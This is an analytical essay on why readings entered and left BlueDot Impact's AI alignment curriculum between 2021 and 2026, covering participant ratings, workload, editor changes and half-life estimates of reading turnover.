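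In 2022, the organisers did not know whether participants were doing the readings. By March 2024, participants could tick off and rate each one on the course website. *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reports 6,118 ratings of core resources, with an average of 4.35 out of 5. About 91% of the core resources averaged more than 4. The average for all 8,400 ratings was 4.27, so ratings outside the core must have averaged about 4.1.

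Two core resources, *Nvidia: The chip maker that became an AI superpower* and *What is mechanistic interpretability?*, shared the lowest average, 3.7. BlueDot Impact removed the Nvidia article when it reworked the first weeks of the course. It kept the interpretability article, along with one on getting feedback (3.8) and one on trends in computing power (3.9), because Jones had looked for substitutes and found none that taught the same points.

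The two lowest-rated articles had the same score, but only one was removed, so a poor rating was not enough to remove a reading. The designers also needed a replacement, or a reason to think the course could do without one. A reading can therefore stay in a syllabus after a revision even though the syllabus editor would gladly replace it.

BlueDot Impact had put out a call for better introductions to interpretability, and a replacement may have arrived soon afterwards. By 2024–25, its interpretability unit opened with an article with a different title. Jones reports that the interpretability session had the highest resource ratings of the June 2024 course but also drew the most complaints, because several participants found the readings very hard.

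Designers can learn little from ratings about whether a resource is too easy or too hard. In March, very low ratings came about equally from people who found a resource too easy and people who found the same resource too hard. Jones took this as a sign that the balance was right and that there was no need to split the course by technical skill. An average rating can also hide a problem that matters to designers. For example, a few facilitators wanted easier readings on scalable oversight, a topic for which BlueDot Impact had written its own introduction because it could find no good alternative.

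Difficulty probably played a part in Ngo's revisions too. In a survey after the summer 2021 round, participants often said they were still confused about mesa-optimisers. Ngo wanted to avoid that term when he looked for simpler texts than *Risks from Learned Optimization*. In his notes to the late-2022 list, Ngo still describes that work as the original presentation of the problem.

### Cutting to save time

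BlueDot Impact removed some core resources from the heaviest sessions in response to feedback that participants had too much to read. In the survey after the March 2024 course, 3% of responses included complaints that the content was too intense or that the listed reading times were too low. Jones doesn't give the titles of the removed resources. BlueDot also looked for texts that people could read faster, which favours short introductions over research papers.

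The complaint about reading times came up again after the June course, especially for technical texts. This is a problem for any retention rate weighted by listed time. If a paper listed at 35 minutes takes an hour, the weighted rate understates how much of the workload changes when an editor removes that paper.

Demoting a reading to save time leaves it on the page for anyone who wants it, but in practice few people do. Jones found that further resources were rarely read by more than 20 participants, and concluded that the designers should spend most of their effort on the core. The count leaves out texts that had previously been core, because they would have skewed the figures, so it doesn't directly measure how many people still read a text after its demotion. Some people may also have read a text without ticking it off.

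In interviews with participants in its June 2024 course, BlueDot Impact found that almost everyone completed the mandatory readings each week, but few did the optional ones. Participants who wanted to know more usually looked for material themselves. The organisers could interview only people who had stayed until the project phase, and those who dropped out probably read less.

A demoted text therefore loses most of its audience, much as a removed one does. This supports counting demotions as losses when measuring what participants learn from. But a demotion can be a very mild judgement on the text, since the designers may still consider it correct and worth reading.

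### The changes of June 2024

According to BlueDot Impact (2024), the designers cut the introductory week on machine learning less because of its readings than because participants had to complete it in the same week as an icebreaker session and confused the two. They moved the most important content into week 1 and pushed some of week 1 into week 2. They made other readings optional after realising that participants didn't strictly need them to understand the rest of the course.

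The designers had several reasons for adding a session on robustness (resistance to deliberate attacks), unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model) and control. Researchers were actively working on robustness and unlearning, participants had asked about them, and the course did not cover them. AI control had been in the week on technical governance, where it was a little out of place. The designers also wanted eight sessions instead of seven, to match their other courses.

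After the course, Jones considered dropping control again, because nothing later in the course depended on it and there were few good resources on it. Researchers were still developing the subject. The topic seems to have stayed in BlueDot Impact's course, since TAISI's near-copy still had "Robustness unlearning and control" as week 5 in autumn 2025.

The clearest reference to newer research is in a footnote, where BlueDot Impact mentions replacing specific resources to account for the previous three months of progress in the field. It does not name the resources or say how many there were. The designers also planned to keep editing the course from week to week, so two groups in the same run might have had slightly different reading lists.

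Even so, the designers did not think the field's progress called for a general rewrite. Feedback on the March version had been excellent, so they planned to leave the course much as it was, apart from the changes to sessions and projects.

### Removed without being refuted

Agent foundations gradually lost its place. In November 2021, it had two core readings in a week it shared with interpretability. A year later, it was one of three topics in the last week of readings. Reynolds records that in early 2023 it was only the alternative to a default week on governance. In March 2024, the sessions BlueDot Impact lists go straight from interpretability to technical governance.

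One person who regretted the removal cited it as a reason to create a separate course on conceptual alignment research. But this commenter also called the decision quite reasonable, because agent foundations was less pressing if powerful AI might arrive soon, and most beginners would get little from a week on it. Many might leave the session wondering why they had been taught it, the commenter added.

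Neither reason implies that the research is wrong. In late 2022, Ngo noted many disagreements about its usefulness, specifically how relevant it was to systems based on deep learning. Participants interviewed in June 2024 were also divided. Some wanted less theory and more practical work such as interpretability, while one asked for a week on agent foundations.

BlueDot Impact included agent foundations in a guide to what its October 2024 course had left out. It described the field as, in some ways, the basic science of alignment, and pointed out that future AI systems may not resemble today's. It said it left the field out because an eight-week, part-time course can't cover everything.

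The guide also covers these topics:

- developmental interpretability, the study of how a model's structure changes during training
- shard theory, which explains an agent's behaviour by many influences that apply in different contexts instead of a single goal
- research on how several AI systems interact
- "model organisms" of misalignment, which are deceptive systems that researchers build in order to study them
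- technical work on moral philosophy
- imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning

BlueDot Impact had published almost the same guide for the June course, so the designers seem to have kept these omissions for at least two runs.

The designers come closer to a scientific objection on imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning, both core subjects in 2021. BlueDot Impact observes that training a language model on internet text, which is a form of imitation learning, has not produced aligned systems. Ngo had written that the case for using inverse reinforcement learning on tasks too hard for people to judge depends on implausibly accurate models of human irrationality. Both comments are about the limits of an approach and don't show that the lecture or papers on it had become inaccurate.

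Dropping a whole topic can greatly increase turnover. Counting the 2023 unit on agent foundations would add seven lost readings, even though a single decision about time and relevance may have removed them all.

### New aims and new editors

When feedback is divided, designers can use their aims for the course to decide what to change. In the June 2024 interviews, as many people thought the course paid too much attention to near-term risks as thought it paid too much to long-term ones. Some facilitators found the focus on catastrophic risks unclear. Jones agreed and blamed session 2, the only session whose resources had an average rating of 4 or lower. The changes planned for October were meant to fix the unclear focus and the session's vague learning objectives.

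The 2025 redesign changed the courses' aim much more. BlueDot Impact (2025) traces this change to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024 and whose results surprised even experts. The organisation reviewed its courses and decided they "weren't comprehensive enough for what's coming". Its staff interviewed more than fifty experts and planned a new set of courses around several layers of defence, from preventing the training of dangerous models to helping society withstand attacks.

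The plan had four parallel tracks for different kinds of work. The *Technical AI Safety* track was for machine-learning engineers, whereas Ngo had designed the Cambridge curriculum for people from many backgrounds. By February 2026, BlueDot Impact listed four courses, one of which was *Technical AI Safety* and none of which was an alignment course.

Progress in AI prompted this redesign, but the designers complained about what the courses lacked, so it is hard to call the old readings obsolete. The organisation now wants to train more engineers and policymakers, and it may drop an explanation of AI debate that is still correct to make room for something those people need more.

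The people involved changed along with the aims. Ngo still maintained the list in late 2022, but Jones wrote the reviews of the 2024 courses. In its 2025 announcement, BlueDot Impact describes Jones as a former specialist now working at Anthropic and seeks new specialists to design each track. So the two intervals with the lowest retention, 12% and 22%, both seem to include a change of editor.

None of the designers cites a change of editor as a reason for replacing a reading, which is unsurprising because a new editor would probably explain a choice by the merits of the texts. The editor also changed at about the same time as the course was redesigned, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

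### Sorting the changes by cause

The table below classifies ten changes that the designers documented. Some have more than one cause.

| Change | Reason given | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's report added, 2021 | Explained goal-directed AI better | Better explanation |
| Agent foundations dropped by March 2024 | Later, the limits of an eight-week course | Time |
| New introduction to scalable oversight, 2024 | No good alternative | Better explanation |
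| Nvidia article removed, 2024 | Among the least-liked resources | Poor rating |
| Core readings cut from heavy sessions, 2024 | Too much to read | Time |
| Introductory week dropped, June 2024 | Confusing schedule; some readings unnecessary | Course structure |
| Robustness, unlearning and control session added, June 2024 | Gaps in coverage, participants' interest | Change of aim, partly newer research |
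| Unnamed readings replaced, June 2024 | Three months of progress | Newer research |
| Session 2 reworked, October 2024 | Low ratings, unclear objectives | Poor ratings and change of aim |
| Set of courses redesigned, 2025 | Courses not comprehensive enough after o3 | Change of aim, partly newer developments |

Newer research is the main cause of one change and part of the cause of two others. Because one row can stand for a single article or an entire course, these counts can't be read as shares of readings. To see how separating newer research from other causes affects a half-life, we need a list of the individual readings that were dropped.

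Ngo's first five weeks provide one, with five demotions among twenty core readings in about a year. Suppose that readings leave at a constant rate, with an overall half-life of T, and that a share p of the losses are due to newer research. Newer research alone then removes readings at p times the overall rate, so the half-life from that cause is

T / p

This treats a reading that left the syllabus for another reason as censored, the way a medical study might treat a patient who moved away. With T at 2.4 years, the result depends on how one explains the five demotions.

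Texts from 2022 replaced four of the readings. Langosco and colleagues' experiments and Steinhardt's post covered the ideas of *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Ngo's own paper on alignment and deep learning replaced Carlsmith's report, and a newer application of human feedback, by Ouyang and colleagues, replaced the post on summarising. Inverse reinforcement learning had no direct successor.

| Demotions that count as obsolescence | Number | Half-life (years) |
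|---|---|---|
| All of them | 5 | 2.4 |
| Those with a successor from 2022 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Those whose successor reported new experiments | 2 | 6.0 |
| Only the post on summarising, whose successor applied the same method to a newer model | 1 | 12.0 |
| Those that Ngo explicitly attributed to newer research | 0 | No estimate |

The same twenty readings can therefore give a half-life of two and a half years or twelve. Sampling error adds more uncertainty. With two losses out of twenty, the 95% interval for the half-life runs from about two to 24 years, even if the decisions were independent. For the whole 2021–2026 series, the best-fitting retention rate of 41% a year implies a half-life of about nine months. If one loss in five were due to newer research, counting only those losses would raise the half-life to almost four years.

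The calculation also assumes that the causes are independent, which is doubtful. An editor might cut a hard paper for its difficulty months before newer research would have displaced it. The estimated half-life from newer research would then be too long. The estimate also leaves out outdated readings that stayed on the list because nobody had found a substitute.

Between the 2023 archive and the 2024–25 lists, 23 readings on the three main topics left the core, and BlueDot Impact's reviews don't give an individual reason for any of these removals. The Nvidia article was probably not among the 23, because it belonged to an earlier part of the course. According to BlueDot Impact, the alignment course did not run between March 2023 and March 2024, so the designers could have made many of the changes in that year, before the first of these reviews.

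Explanations written afterwards may make the decisions seem tidier than they were. Jones mentions the Nvidia article's low rating, but the designers were already reworking the weeks it belonged to and might have cut it even with a rating of 4.5. The announcement of the June changes also included praise from graduates and an appeal for staff and funds, so BlueDot Impact had a reason to present its edits as improvements. A log kept at the time of each edit, with the title, its replacement and a one-line reason, would be better evidence than either account.
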